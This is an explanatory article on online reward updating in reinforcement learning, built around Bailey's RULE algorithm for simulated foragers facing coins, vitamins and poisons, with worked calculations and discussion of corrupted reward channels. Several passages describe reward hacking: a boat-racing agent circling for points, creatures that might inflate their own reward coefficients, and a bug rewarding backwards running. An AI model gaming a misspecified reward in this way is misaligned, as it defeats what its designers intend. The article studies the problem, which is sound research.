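# Online reward updating: can agents correct wrong or outdated rewards while they act?

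## Reward coefficients, reward expectations and what experience can correct

Online reward updating means changing an agent's rewards, or the amount of reward it expects, while the agent is acting. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or a robot) tries out actions, receives a number called the reward, and learns to favour actions that bring more reward. In most applications, engineers train the agent, stop its learning before putting it to use, and retrain it when its performance drops. An agent that updates online keeps changing during use, and nobody resets its environment after a mistake.

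Suppose such an agent earns reward by collecting coins, which are plentiful and harmless at first. If the coins later run out, the agent wastes time searching for them, but it can learn to stop from its falling rewards. Suppose instead that the coins become poisonous, so that each one the agent collects harms it. It should stop in this case too, but the reward may not reflect the harm, and then more experience of the same kind does not help.

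### What the agent earns and what it expects

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, built a simulated world of small foraging creatures, and the coins come from there. The creatures' reward is a weighted sum. Slightly shortened, it reads

R = θ_food · f + θ_offspring · b + θ_pain · p + θ_coins · c

where f is the mass of food eaten, b the number of offspring produced, p the pain suffered and c the net gain in coins. (The full formula has three more terms, for other things that the creatures can give one another.) Each kind of event in the sum is a reward component. The number θ in front of it is its reward coefficient, which fixes how much reward one unit of the component gives. Bailey set the coefficient at 0.3 for food, 1 for offspring, −1 for pain and 0.3 for coins. A creature that eats two units of food and picks up ten coins therefore receives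 0.6 + 3.0 = 3.6.

With these values, a creature gets more reward from four coins than from a child. Bailey found the starting values by trial and error, looking for a population that would sustain itself, and did not present them as ideal. He included the coins so that the creatures would spend time and energy on something that gave them nothing except reward.

An agent can know that a coin gives 0.3 reward without knowing how many coins it will find in an hour of searching. For that it needs a reward expectation, which is an estimate, learned from past experience, of how much reward a behaviour or component will bring. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which is usually a trained network. In a simple agent, the coefficients determine the reward, the reward trains the expectations, and the expectations steer the policy. Ordinary learning changes the expectations and the policy but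 not the coefficients. According to Bailey, an agent with a fixed reward function can adapt only by finding new ways to meet the same objective.

### Learning from a prediction error

The basic rule for learning an expectation fits on one line:

V ← V + η(r − V)

V is the expectation, r is the reward just received, and η (eta) is the step size, a number between 0 and 1. The difference r − V is the prediction error. The rule moves V a fraction η of the way towards r.

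Suppose an agent's coin coefficient is 0.3 and it expects ten coins from each round of foraging, so its expected reward V is 3.0. If the supply falls to two coins a round, the reward r is 0.6 and the prediction error is −2.4. With a learning rate η of 0.2, V drops by 0.48 to 2.52. In the next round the error is −1.92, and V drops to 2.14. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining gap between V and r, so after n rounds V = 0.6 + 2.4 × 0.8ⁿ. After ten rounds, V is about 0.86.

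When an agent changes its behaviour depends on its alternatives. Suppose a round spent eating brings a reward of 1.5. The coin expectation falls below that at the fifth update, when it reaches 1.39, and an agent that always picks the behaviour with the highest expectation switches to eating. Its coin expectation then stays at 1.39, more than twice the true value, because the agent no longer gathers the evidence that would lower it further. This error does no harm here, but if the coins return to ten a round, the agent will never find out.

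Designers deal with this by forcing some random trials. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026), a study of a simulated population whose members gather energy and divide, uses the same learning rule with the same step size of 0.2. (In this paper θ is the learned expectation, whereas Bailey uses θ for a coefficient.) Each individual picks at random among its three actions 5% of the time, so it tries an action it currently disfavours about once in 60 choices. Experience therefore corrects an expectation that is too high much faster than one that is too low, because the agent acts on a high expectation and soon receives less than it expected, but avoids an action it underrates until a random trial.

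Instead of using a fixed step size η, an agent could average all the rewards it has ever received from coins. This is the same rule with η = 1/n at the nth reward. The average gives a better estimate in a world that never changes, because random ups and downs cancel out, but it adapts more and more slowly in a changing one. After 100 rounds at 3.0, the first poor round lowers the average by 0.024, compared with 0.48 under the fixed step. Ten poor rounds lower it only to 2.78. The agent would need about 830 poor rounds to get down to 0.86, and more than 8,000 if it had first had 1,000 good rounds.

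With η fixed at 0.2, the latest reward makes up 20% of the estimate, the one before it 16%, and a reward from ten rounds earlier about 2%. Old evidence fades at the same rate however long the agent has been running. But if the coin harvest varies at random from round to round, the estimate V never settles. Its standard deviation is one third of the rewards' standard deviation at η = 0.2 and nearly 0.6 of it at η = 0.5. A designer will accept this extra noise only if they expect frequent change.

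Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, include this preference for fixed steps in a broader argument that agents in use should keep learning as long as they receive a reward. They cite a 2023 experiment by Abel and colleagues in which the environment kept switching and a learner with a fixed step size consistently outperformed one that converged. They also cite the commercial code-completion tool Cursor Tab, which learns from programmers' responses to its suggestions in cycles of one and a half to two hours. It ended up showing 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

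That is decent evidence that online updating can work outside the laboratory, at least for expectations and policies. A higher acceptance rate shows that the tool got better at producing suggestions that people accept, but counting more acceptances will not establish whether acceptance is the right thing to reward.

### When the coins turn poisonous

If the supply returns to ten coins a round and every coin is poisonous, but the coefficient stays at 0.3, the agent collects ten coins and receives a reward of 3.0. It expected 3.0, so the prediction error is zero and the rule does not change V.

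| State of the world | Coins per round | Coefficient θ | Reward r | Expectation V | Error r − V | V after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins plentiful and harmless | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Coins scarce | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.0 | −2.4 | 2.52 |
| Coins plentiful and poisonous | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The numbers for harmless and poisonous coins are identical, so no adjustment to the learning rule can separate them. A larger η changes nothing because the error it multiplies is zero. Planning further ahead does not help either, because an agent that plans a hundred rounds ahead just adds up a hundred forecasts, all based on 0.3 per coin.

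When the coins are scarce, the agent has an outdated expectation. Its estimate was accurate until the environment changed, and the coefficient is not at fault. When the coins are poisonous, the estimate is still accurate, since ten coins do bring 3.0, but the coefficient of 0.3 is misspecified. A misspecified coefficient rewards something more or less than it contributes to the outcome that matters. If coins became nourishing and the coefficient stayed near zero, it would be too low, and the agent would walk past food without any prediction error to correct its behavior.

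Behdin and colleagues make a similar distinction when they list the reasons why a deployed agent's world changes. They separate changes in the environment's dynamics, such as seasons or ageing hardware, from evolving goals, where the reward function itself ought to change because priorities or regulations have. They give both as reasons for an agent to never stop learning, but the two need different remedies. If the goal changes and nobody updates the reward, an agent that keeps learning will keep improving at the old goal. They concede something close to this in replying to objections, where they limit their position to settings in which the reward signal exists and can be trusted, which excludes the case of poisonous coins rewarded at 0.3 each.

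Coins are only one component of the reward. Poison may also cause pain, or weaken the creature so that it eats less, and both reduce the total. In Bailey's world an early death subtracts 1, and a dead creature earns nothing more from food or offspring. If the harm affects another component soon enough, and that component has enough weight, ordinary learning can steer the policy away from coins without changing the coin coefficient. But ten lethal coins add 3.0 and the death subtracts only 1, so the policy will still favor the coins unless the creature also loses more than 2.0 in future reward from food and offspring and its learning connects that loss with the coins. This correction therefore depends on the other coefficients being right.

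In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) analysed how well an agent can do when it has only the reward signal to learn from. They distinguish the true reward, which reflects what the designers intend, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. A "corruption function" maps the true reward to the observed one, and the mapping can differ between states of the world. One of their examples is a boat-racing game in which an agent earned a high observed reward by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly. Its true reward was very low, because it lost every race.

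Their main negative result concerns regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than it would under the best policy chosen with full knowledge of the world. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no policy can have a worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and a true reward of x in one world becomes 1 − x in the other. The corruption also changes, so that the observed rewards are the same in both.

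Suppose a step in the coin field is truly worth 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in its mirror, but the agent observes 0.8 in both. Over 100 steps in the field, it gains 90 in one world and 10 in the other, with the same history of observed rewards. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it must behave the same way in both, and it forgoes in one world whatever it gains in the other.

The theorem allows the reward to be wrong anywhere and in any way. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because under that assumption the observed reward has effectively no connection to the true one. Real situations are seldom that bad, and a designer often knows of some states where the reward is correct, such as a test laboratory. But this knowledge may not be enough. The same paper shows that agents that reason correctly about possible corruption, by Bayesian updating, can come close to the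 maximum regret even under assumptions that make the problem much easier. The more promising remedy in the paper is richer data, such as observations of what a human supervisor does, which gives the agent evidence about the true reward besides the reward it observes.

### The outer standard and the three places of correction

Calling 0.3 wrong requires an outer standard, meaning whatever a correction is finally judged by. For a forager it might be survival, for the racing boat its place at the finish, and for a household robot the opinion of the people it works for. Designers do not always write this standard down. Bailey doubts that anyone will find a single measure of success for an animal in an ecosystem, and so deliberately leaves the standard implicit and lets creatures that behave badly die out.

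An agent's reward can disagree with the outer standard even where both look like measures of success. In *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, an individual's reward can reinforce division even though repeated division harms the ecology as a whole. The outer standard can also be unsound in practice. Everitt and colleagues mention supervisors who are deceived or improperly influenced, and an agent that faithfully adopts such a supervisor's corrections will end up with worse coefficients than it had before.

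Where a correction happens also affects its speed and the evidence available to it. Within-lifetime correction changes one agent before it dies, is reset or is replaced, as when V falls from 3.0 to 2.52. An agent can also revise its own coefficients during its life if its designer gives it a second rule for doing so and a signal that reflects the outer standard. Within-lifetime correction can be quick because every round may bring evidence, but the agent has to survive to use that evidence, so it cannot learn from a coin that kills it at the first touch.

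Between-generation correction passes a changed expectation or coefficient to an agent's offspring or successor while the population keeps running. Bailey's algorithm, RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), does this by comparing the reward a parent has received with the reward it expected. RULE changes coefficients only when a creature produces offspring, however much evidence has come in before then. But deaths now provide information, because creatures that poison themselves leave fewer young to inherit their coefficients. This works only if the population lasts long enough, and in Bailey's experiments a population that dies out is not restarted.

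An outside party, usually a person, can rewrite a coefficient directly or give feedback that the agent uses to work out a new one. People can know that the coins are poisonous before any agent has touched one, and foraging can't provide that knowledge so early. But people can also notice the poison late or not at all.

Even a perfect correction of the coefficient may take time to change behaviour. Suppose someone changes the coin coefficient from 0.3 to −0.3. The agent still expects 3.0 from a round of collecting ten coins. After one round, it receives −3.0 and lowers its expectation to 1.8. Three more rounds lower it to 0.84, 0.07 and then −0.54. If the agent collects whenever it expects a gain, it will pick up forty more poisonous coins after the error has been fixed. An agent with a frozen policy would never stop. An agent that stores a forecast of coins, and multiplies it by the coefficient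 only when it chooses, would stop at once, because it would calculate −3.0 for ten coins before taking a step.

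## Simulated foragers that stopped collecting coins

In Bailey's main experiment, the coins were harmless to touch. Fetching one took a little time and energy, which hardly mattered while coins were scarce. He then added more and more coins, until a creature that went after every one had too little time to eat and breed. Bailey tested whether a population could lower its own reward for coins before collecting them drove it extinct, with nobody restarting the world or pointing out the mistake.

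### The creatures and their seven rewards

The creatures, which Bailey calls Ents, are balls that move on a flat surface. They eat plants, one another, and cakes that they make from inedible fruit. They use energy in everything they do, and even when they do nothing. A creature that runs out of stored energy burns its own body, and it dies when it has lost a quarter of its peak lean mass. With enough food, it can live for 200 seconds of simulated time. A newborn has enough energy for about 10 seconds. A creature that is large enough and has stored enough energy can enter a state in which it produces a child when another creature touches it. Each run begins with 100 creatures and 100 plants.

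The creatures' reward has components for food, offspring, pain and coins, and three more for other things that one creature can give another: cakes, a free service such as grooming, and a skill that takes effort to acquire but that its owner keeps after sharing it. Each of these three has a coefficient of 0.1. The coefficient for coins is 0.3, and one coin gives as much reward as a kilogram of food. Bailey set it that high because the test needed creatures that would work hard for coins.

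RULE can change every coefficient except the one for pain, which stays at −1 as a fixed reference for the others. If it could change too, all seven coefficients could double together, which would double every reward without changing the best way to behave.

Before the experiments, Bailey trained the creatures' policy with these coefficients, restarting the world whenever the population died out, until the population could sustain itself and collected coins reliably. He then ran the trained policy for another 10,000 seconds with learning switched off and measured how much reward mothers of each age had usually accumulated from each component. He used these totals as the starting expectations.

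### What RULE does at a birth

RULE works through the same steps for each component that it can change:

1. From the moment a creature is born, RULE keeps a running total A of the reward it has received from the component.
2. When the creature becomes a mother, RULE looks up the expectation E for her age. Ages fall into bins of 20 seconds, and she inherited the expectations from her own mother.
3. RULE compares A with E.
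4. If A is larger, RULE raises the expectation for that age by a fixed step α and the coefficient by a fixed step β. If A is smaller, it lowers both by the same steps. If the two are equal, it changes neither.
5. The child inherits the adjusted expectations and coefficients. The father passes on genes but has no say in the rewards.

For coins, Bailey lists a β of 0.0114. Suppose a mother gives birth at age 95 seconds, and her inherited coin expectation for that age is 0.6, or two coins' worth. If she has collected three coins, her total is 0.9, and her child starts with a coin coefficient of 0.3114. If she has collected one, her total is 0.3, and her child starts with 0.2886. A mother with thirty coins would also pass on 0.3114, because RULE uses only the direction of the difference.

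Under the ordinary learning rule, an expectation moves further when the prediction error is bigger, so it settles near the average reward. With equal steps up and down, it settles at the median, where as many mothers exceed the expectation as fall short of it. A mother who finds a heap of coins by chance therefore has no more influence on the next generation than a mother who finds one coin more than expected. Bailey describes the overall process as close to a majority vote, with one vote for each birth.

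Because this correction happens between generations, a creature that never gives birth contributes nothing to it. However, the algorithm as Bailey wrote it out adjusts the mother's own stored values before copying them to the child. Taken literally, a mother's rewards also shift by one step each time she gives birth, and her next child starts from the shifted values. In his description in words, Bailey mentions only what the offspring receive. The difference is small because a mother gives birth only about four times in a full lifetime.

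### How many coins kill a population

Bailey first measured how many coins a population could survive without adapting. He froze the trained policy and ran it ten times at each of ten constant supply rates, from 0 to 80 coins per 10-second cycle. Up to 30 coins per cycle, the supply did not affect survival. Between 30 and 50, the risk of extinction rose with the supply, and at 50 or more, every population died out.

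The collapses were often sudden. Bailey explains that when some creatures die, the survivors have more coins each, so they spend even more of their time collecting, and more of them starve. A population near the limit can look healthy until shortly before it dies out.

In the main experiment, the supply began at a safe 10 coins per cycle and rose steadily, reaching 150 after 10,000 seconds at the faster rate and 107 at the slower rate. It passed 50, the level that always killed a frozen population, after about 2,900 seconds (roughly 14 maximum lifespans) at the faster rate and 4,100 seconds (roughly 21) at the slower rate. Runs could last up to 20,000 seconds.

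Bailey switched continuous policy learning, gene evolution and RULE on or off in six combinations. With gene evolution, children inherit a mixture of their parents' genes with small random changes. These genes set traits such as body size, lifespan and speed, but not the reward coefficients. He used RULE only together with learning, because a frozen policy would not respond to new rewards. As a control, he also ran each combination with the supply held at 10 coins per cycle, and every control population survived.

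| Learning | Gene evolution | RULE | Faster rise in coins | Slower rise in coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0 of 10 survived; mean collapse at 5,020 s | 0 of 10; 6,192 s |
| No | Yes | No | 0 of 10; 3,920 s | 0 of 10; 4,940 s |
| Yes | No | No | 0 of 10; 7,925 s | 0 of 10; 9,970 s |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0 of 10; 5,940 s | 0 of 10; 8,930 s |
| Yes | No | Yes | 10 of 12 survived (83%) | 8 of 10 survived (80%) |
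| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 of 12; 7,340 s | 9 of 12 survived (75%) |

(Anyone who looks up the original results table should know that its caption swaps the labels for the faster and slower rates.)

Learning with fixed coefficients delayed collapse, but no population survived. Bailey puts the delay at about half, while the mean collapse times in the table give nearly 60%. With RULE and no gene evolution, most populations survived to the end. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, because if RULE had no effect, the probability that all ten survivors at the faster rate were in the RULE group would be about 1 in 10,000.

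In the surviving populations, the coin coefficient ended at an average of 0.04 at the faster rate and 0.03 at the slower one. The food coefficient ended at 0.32 and the offspring coefficient at 0.97, both close to their starting values, so RULE had mainly changed the reward that was causing the trouble. The creatures still picked up nearby coins, but they no longer left food or a possible mate to get one. Most came to live outside the area where the coins fell.

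Four of the 22 populations with RULE and no gene evolution still died out. According to Bailey, some populations changed their behaviour in time but had become so small that a run of bad luck could wipe them out. A population can therefore die out even after its coefficient is right again.

### Why learning alone was too slow

Bailey points out that better policies existed under the original rewards, even with a coin coefficient of 0.3. A creature that collected fewer coins could have avoided the penalty for early death, eaten more and had more children, and so earned more reward in total. The populations died out before they found such a policy. They might have found one with many restarts, but the experiment allowed none.

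The training settings suggest a further reason. The learning method discounts future reward by a factor of 0.99 per time step, and there are 50 steps in a second, so a reward 2 seconds away counts for 37% of its value. The penalty for starving is 1, but when starvation is 10 seconds away, the penalty counts for only about 0.007 in training the policy. A coin within reach is worth 0.3, more than forty times as much. Training with this discount will therefore give little weight to starvation until shortly before it happens.

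The policy also changed slowly. Bailey set it to update after every 320,000 recorded experiences. One hundred creatures produce 5,000 a second, so an update comes about every 64 seconds. Learning therefore slowed as the population fell, which was when the creatures most needed to learn. With 20 creatures, the wait is 320 seconds, longer than any creature lives.

These figures are calculated from the listed settings. Bailey did not test a learner with a longer horizon or more frequent updates, which might have lasted longer without RULE. The experiment shows only that, with this learner and one chance at survival, changing the coefficient worked where learning under the old one failed. The learner with RULE had the same slow policy updates and short horizon. Lowering the coin coefficient helped because it reduced the immediate reward for a coin, so the policy did not have to look far ahead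 to prefer food.

### How births carry the information

The comparison between A and E cannot detect harm. Under RULE alone, a mother who has collected more coins than expected passes on a higher coin coefficient, even if collecting them nearly starved her. The higher coefficient inclines her child to collect more coins.

The information about harm comes from who gives birth. Creatures that spend their time on coins eat less, reach breeding condition less often and die sooner, so on average they have fewer young. Those that collect few coins have more, and each birth passes on a lower coefficient. If the mothers start out with similar coefficients, the average changes from one generation to the next by

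β × (share of births above expectation − share of births below expectation)

Suppose the parents all have a coefficient of 0.3, and a heavy collector has one child while light collectors have two between them. The heavy collector's child has a coefficient of 0.3114 and the other two children have 0.2886, so the mean falls to 0.296. If heavy and light collectors had equal numbers of children, the increases and decreases would cancel and the mean would stay at 0.300. These numbers and those in the next paragraph are illustrative calculations using Bailey's step size, not measurements from his runs.

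For the coefficient to fall from 0.3 to 0.03, a line of descent needs about 24 more downward steps than upward ones. If light collectors always had twice as many births as heavy collectors, the population average would fall by 0.0038 per generation and reach 0.03 in about 71 generations. At the faster rate, a population with learning alone lasts about 7,900 seconds, or 79 generations if mothers are 100 seconds old on average. A two-to-one imbalance would therefore bring the coefficient down only just in time, although a partial reduction would already help.

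Bailey's record of individual births fits this account. The coin coefficients first spread out. Some lines of descent collected more and more coins as their coefficients climbed well above 0.3, while the coefficients of others fell. As the supply grew, the lines with high coefficients left fewer descendants, and the spread narrowed towards zero. Even late in a run, small groups with higher coefficients kept appearing and dying out. Bailey regards these groups as useful exploration, because they would be the first to prosper if coins ever became worth having.

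It is unclear, though, why the average coefficient fell from the start. The rising supply of coins, which doubles in about the first 700 seconds at the faster rate, should have pushed most mothers above their expectations and worked against the correction. Either differences in breeding must have outweighed the rising supply, or a few creatures must have taken most of the coins and left the typical mother with fewer than expected. A count of births above and below expectation would show which, but the published results include only the coefficients, the population sizes and the coins collected.

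### One policy for every creature

All the creatures share one policy, a single network trained on their pooled experience. Bailey lists the network's inputs, which include what a creature sees around it, how close it is to starving, how many coins it is carrying, and whether it is ready to breed. The creature's own reward coefficients are not on the list. Two creatures in the same situation therefore behave alike, apart from chance, even if one has a coin coefficient of 0.5 and the other 0.05.

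The coefficients seem to affect behavior through the population average. Each creature's experience goes into a common pool with a reward calculated from its own coefficients. As more creatures are born with low coin coefficients, the average reward for a coin in the pool falls, and the next policy update makes every creature slightly less inclined to collect coins. Even a newborn with a coefficient of 0.03 becomes less inclined to collect them only as the average falls.

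Something other than the coefficient must then explain why some creatures collect more coins than others, and why Bailey found that heavy collectors tend to have children who also collect heavily. Place of birth is a likely cause, because newborns appear beside their mothers, so a mother who lives among the coins has children who start life there too. Bailey does not examine this, but it would produce the lines of descent he describes even though all their members follow the same policy.

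The shared policy also shows what RULE adds to plain selection. If coefficients changed at random from mother to child, with no comparison of A and E, a low coin coefficient would not make its owner collect less. It would therefore not help its owner breed, and selection would have almost no effect on it. RULE instead adjusts the child's coefficient according to the mother's behaviour. A mother who collected little and bred well passes on a lower coefficient, whatever the reason she collected little. Bailey did not run the version with random changes, so this argument is untested. It would also not apply to populations in which each creature has its own policy, because inborn rewards can then directly affect their owner's chances of breeding.

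### The size of the step

Changing the coefficient also changes the reward that RULE will compare next time. If a daughter collects as many coins as her mother did but has a coefficient one step lower, her total is smaller because each coin gives less reward. If her inherited expectation has dropped by less than her total, her total falls short of it, and RULE lowers the coefficient again for her child. The same happens in the next generation, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Upward steps lead to further upward steps in the same way.

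The appendix to Bailey's paper reports this instability. When β was too large, the coefficients always ran to their minimum or maximum. To prevent it, the expectation has to move at least as far as the reward does. If n is the number of coins behind the baseline expectations, one step in the coefficient changes the reward for those coins by nβ, and the expectation moves by α. The condition is

nβ < α, or β < α / n

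Bailey set α at one twenty-fifth of the total baseline expectation T, added up over all age bins, because he wanted an adjustment to take about 25 generations. Since T is n times the coefficient, the limit on β comes to the coefficient divided by 25, which is 0.012 for coins. The step he used, 0.0114, is 95% of that. (The appendix prints the limit as T/n², which does not involve the 25. The listed steps for coins and for the other three currencies all fit the version given here.)

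With this choice, the coefficient and the expectation fall almost in proportion. After 24 net downward steps, the expectations have lost 96% of their baseline total and the coin coefficient has fallen by 91%. A child with a coefficient near 0.03 therefore does not have to match an expectation formed when coins gave ten times as much. By then, a mother needs fewer than half as many coins to beat her expectation as she did at the start, and when she beats it, her child's coefficient goes up again. This may partly explain why the coin coefficient settled a little above zero.

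The 5% margin holds only for the baseline supply. If each creature collects five times as many coins, one step in the coefficient changes its reward by five times as much, but α stays the same. The condition then fails by a wide margin, and small differences between lines of descent should grow on their own. That would help explain why the coefficients spread so far apart early in the experiment. The spread may have helped the population by giving selection more variation to act on. But RULE was tuned for one coin supply and then used with another. Bailey reports no survival rates for other step sizes, so it is unclear how much the 83% and 80% depend on the step size used.

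### When the bodies evolve as well

Adding gene evolution to RULE produced the largest populations in the study when the coin supply rose slowly, but total extinction when it rose faster. Under the slower rise, the creatures' bodies adapted to plentiful coins. Their maximum mass fell from 25 to under 14 kilograms, their maximum lifespan fell from 200 to 118 seconds, and they began to breed at a much smaller size. The population grew sharply from about 14,000 seconds and eventually collected nearly every coin that fell.

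The coin coefficient in these populations was still low, at about 0.03. Many small creatures can clear the ground of coins without neglecting food if each picks up the coins beside it. These creatures no longer abandoned food for coins, which had been the harmful part of the old habit, but a count of collected coins would have suggested that the habit had returned.

At the faster rate all 12 populations collapsed, on average after 7,340 seconds. Bailey suggests that random changes to the genes did more harm than good under pressure. An unlucky combination can stop a forager from breeding, while a lucky one helps only a little, and a shrinking population leaves more coins for each survivor. By the time of the collapse, the relative spread of the genes had grown by about 25%, but they had not yet shifted in any useful direction. The same correction of the coin reward had saved 10 of 12 populations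 with fixed bodies, but it was too slow once the bodies were changing too.

### Could the creatures game their own rewards?

Under RULE, a component that brings more reward than expected gets a higher coefficient, which then brings still more reward for the same behaviour. The policy might therefore learn to behave in whatever way raises the coefficients, which Bailey calls reward hacking. He looked for it in the control runs with RULE and gene evolution, where the supply stayed at 10 coins per cycle. Every adjustable coefficient except the one for offspring had room to rise towards the maximum of 1, but none showed a systematic increase.

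He tentatively suggests that the need to survive stops the coefficients from growing too large. A creature has limited time, so a population that raises its reward for one activity will do less of something else it needs. He leaves open whether agents in a more complex world would find a way around this constraint.

The result is reassuring about this simulation, but the policy had little to gain from influencing rewards. A creature's behaviour mainly changes the rewards of its children, and these do not count towards the mother's return, which the policy learns to maximise. The discount factor also gives almost no weight to anything more than a few seconds ahead. An agent that plans over long periods and goes on living with its changed coefficients would have a much stronger incentive, but the control runs contain no such agent.

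Bailey also considers whether the slow-rate populations with evolved bodies were gaming their rewards, since they survived and collected almost all the coins. He prefers to call it cooperation between the processes changing the bodies, the policy and the coefficients. That seems fair, because the populations also did well at surviving.

But behavior that helps creatures survive may not be what a designer wants. Early in the project, a sign error in the program gave creatures energy for moving backwards instead of taking it away. They soon learned to race backwards in tight circles and stopped eating. Bailey corrected the error by hand. RULE would have had no basis for discouraging the behavior, because running in circles did keep creatures alive in that faulty world.

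The coefficients might not have revealed the problem either. Bailey argues that they do not show what a population's success depends on. He imagines a population whose food coefficient rises to the maximum while the others fall. The population may benefit because it starves out a second species that competes for space, but someone monitoring the coefficients could easily conclude that food itself matters most.

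### Agents that leave no offspring

Bailey expects RULE to suit other populations that compete for limited resources, such as firms, with money in place of energy, expansion in place of reproduction and bankruptcy in place of death. He has not tried this, but firms would at least differ in success, which RULE relies on.

Most robots and programs do not reproduce, so Bailey proposes a variation for them. An agent could replace itself from time to time with an updated version if it had met some condition about its resources. RULE would compare the reward collected over a recent period with the expected reward, and the new version would inherit the adjusted coefficients and expectations. Bailey describes this in a few sentences and did not test it.

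A lone agent of this kind would still make the comparison, but without the births that made it meaningful. Suppose coins become more plentiful and the agent collects more than expected before each replacement. Its coin coefficient rises by 0.0114 each time and reaches the maximum of 1 after 62 replacements. In Bailey's populations, agents that collected fewer coins would have had more children than an agent like this. A lone agent has no such competitors, so nothing counteracts the rising coefficient until the agent fails altogether.

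The opposite error is just as possible. If a drought halves the food supply, the agent eats less than expected, and RULE lowers its coefficient for food. The agent then has less reason to look for food just when it needs to look harder. This would matter less in a population, because underfed mothers would have few children and the lower coefficient would not spread far.

The condition about resources would help a little, because an agent that could replace itself only when its energy store was full would not update during the drought. But the condition affects only when the agent updates, not the direction of the update, so an agent with plenty of food and a growing pile of useless coins would still raise its reward for coins. To restore what selection provided, the designer could run many agents and let the more successful ones overwrite the others. With a single agent, the update would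 need a separate signal of whether the agent's behaviour was benefiting it.

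## The same foragers with beneficial, poisonous and unfamiliar objects

An algorithm that could only lower the reward for coins would also have saved the coin-collecting foragers. To find out whether RULE can raise a reward when a behaviour is worth keeping, Bailey repeated the experiment with two new kinds of coin. In some runs the coins were "vitamins", which helped the creature that picked them up, and in others they were "poisons", which harmed it. He also gave coins or vitamins to creatures that had never encountered either, in a further experiment.

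### Coins that help or harm

Each pickup immediately changed the creature's stored energy and multiplied its chance of becoming ready to have a child. The creatures began with the same policy and coefficients as in the main experiment, with learning and RULE on and gene evolution off.

| Object | Energy per pickup | Chance of breeding | Rise in supply | Populations surviving | Final coin coefficient | Final eating coefficient |
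|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger vitamin | +10 | × 5 | Faster | 6 of 6 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| Weaker vitamin | +0.5 | × 1.25 | Faster | 6 of 6 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Weaker poison | −0.5 | × 0.5 | Slower | 9 of 12 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Stronger poison (label disputed, see below) | −2 | × 0.1 | Faster | 0 of 12 | – | – |

For comparison, a newborn's energy store holds 1 unit, which lasts 10 seconds. Under Bailey's formula, a mother uses about 6 units to have a child, so one stronger vitamin supplies more than enough energy for a child. Bailey does not specify how long the change in breeding chance lasts or whether the effects of several pickups multiply.

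None of the seven reward components rewards stored energy, and Bailey does not list poison among the causes of pain. The damage from poison could therefore affect a creature's reward only later, if the creature died early or had fewer children. This makes the poison runs an example of a misspecified coefficient.

### What happened with vitamins

All 12 populations with vitamins survived. In every one, the coin coefficient reached 1.0, the highest value the program allows, after about 4,000 seconds with stronger vitamins and 8,000 with weaker ones. When Bailey had supplied ordinary coins at the same rate, the coefficient ended at 0.04. The supply, the starting policy and the algorithm were the same, so the difference must come from what the objects did to the creatures. This is good evidence that RULE does not simply reward whatever becomes plentiful.

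The survival of these populations is weaker evidence. The creatures already collected coins reliably at a coefficient of 0.3, and vitamins made the habit more beneficial, so populations with fixed coefficients would probably have survived too. Bailey reports no vitamin or poison runs without RULE.

A stronger vitamin cannot increase RULE's step size, which is fixed. To get from 0.3 to 1.0, a line of descent needs 62 more upward steps than downward ones. Over 4,000 seconds, that is one net upward step every 65 seconds, or about a third of a maximum lifespan. With weaker vitamins, it is one every 130 seconds. A stronger vitamin can speed up the rise only by making mothers breed sooner or by making more of the steps upward. Bailey saw signs of the second effect. With stronger vitamins, few lines of descent moved to lower coefficients, while with weaker ones many did before the higher values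 prevailed.

### Dependence on vitamins

As the coin coefficient rose, the eating coefficient fell from 0.3 to 0.13 with stronger vitamins and to 0.04 with weaker ones. The creatures ate far less ordinary food, and Bailey describes them as reliant on vitamins. The larger drop with weaker vitamins is odd, because they give a twentieth as much energy per pickup and one would expect these creatures to need more other food. Bailey does not discuss this.

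RULE lowered food's coefficient because mothers were eating less than their inherited expectation, not because food had become harmful or less nourishing. The lower coefficient did no harm while the supply of vitamins kept growing, but Bailey did not test what happens when the vitamins run out.

The eating coefficient moves by 0.0095 at each birth, so a lineage would need 28 net upward steps to get from 0.04 back to 0.3. If mothers are 100 seconds old on average, that would take at least 2,800 seconds, and a hungry creature has much less time. But the population might not need the old coefficient back. With no vitamins to pursue, a creature might return to plants for even a small reward. Its inherited expectation for eating would also be low by then, so mothers would soon exceed it and RULE would start raising the coefficient. The slowly updated policy would still have to change before the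 creatures starved. Stopping the vitamins halfway through a run would show whether such a population can recover.

### The race between poison and correction

Nine of the 12 populations facing a slower rise in poison survived. Their coin coefficient ended at 0.01, and they picked up very few poisons and steered around those they came near. All 12 populations facing the faster rise died out, after 4,988 seconds on average. Populations with a frozen policy and ordinary coins had lasted about as long at that rate (5,020 seconds), so learning and RULE together at most offset the extra harm of the poison.

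Bailey describes a race between the harm, which shrinks the population, and the change in behaviour, which lets it grow. For a rough calculation, suppose that 100 creatures pick up every poison. At the start, 10 poisons fall in each 10-second cycle, so each creature takes one every 100 seconds. After 5,000 seconds at the faster rate, 80 fall in each cycle, and each creature takes one every 12.5 seconds. The weaker poison then drains 0.04 units of energy a second from each creature, or 40% of what a newborn uses to stay alive. The stronger kind drains 0.16 units a second, or 160%. As with coins, each death then leaves more poisons for each survivor to pick up.

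Meanwhile, the coefficient can fall only through births. Falling from 0.3 to zero takes about 26 net downward steps. If mothers are again 100 seconds old on average, 5,000 seconds is 50 generations, and the average coefficient has to fall by 0.006 in each. About 76% of births must then come from mothers who collected less than expected. At the slower rate, the supply takes about 7,200 seconds to reach the same level, and the required share drops to 68%. The populations did not need to reach zero, but the extra time also makes a smaller fall easier.

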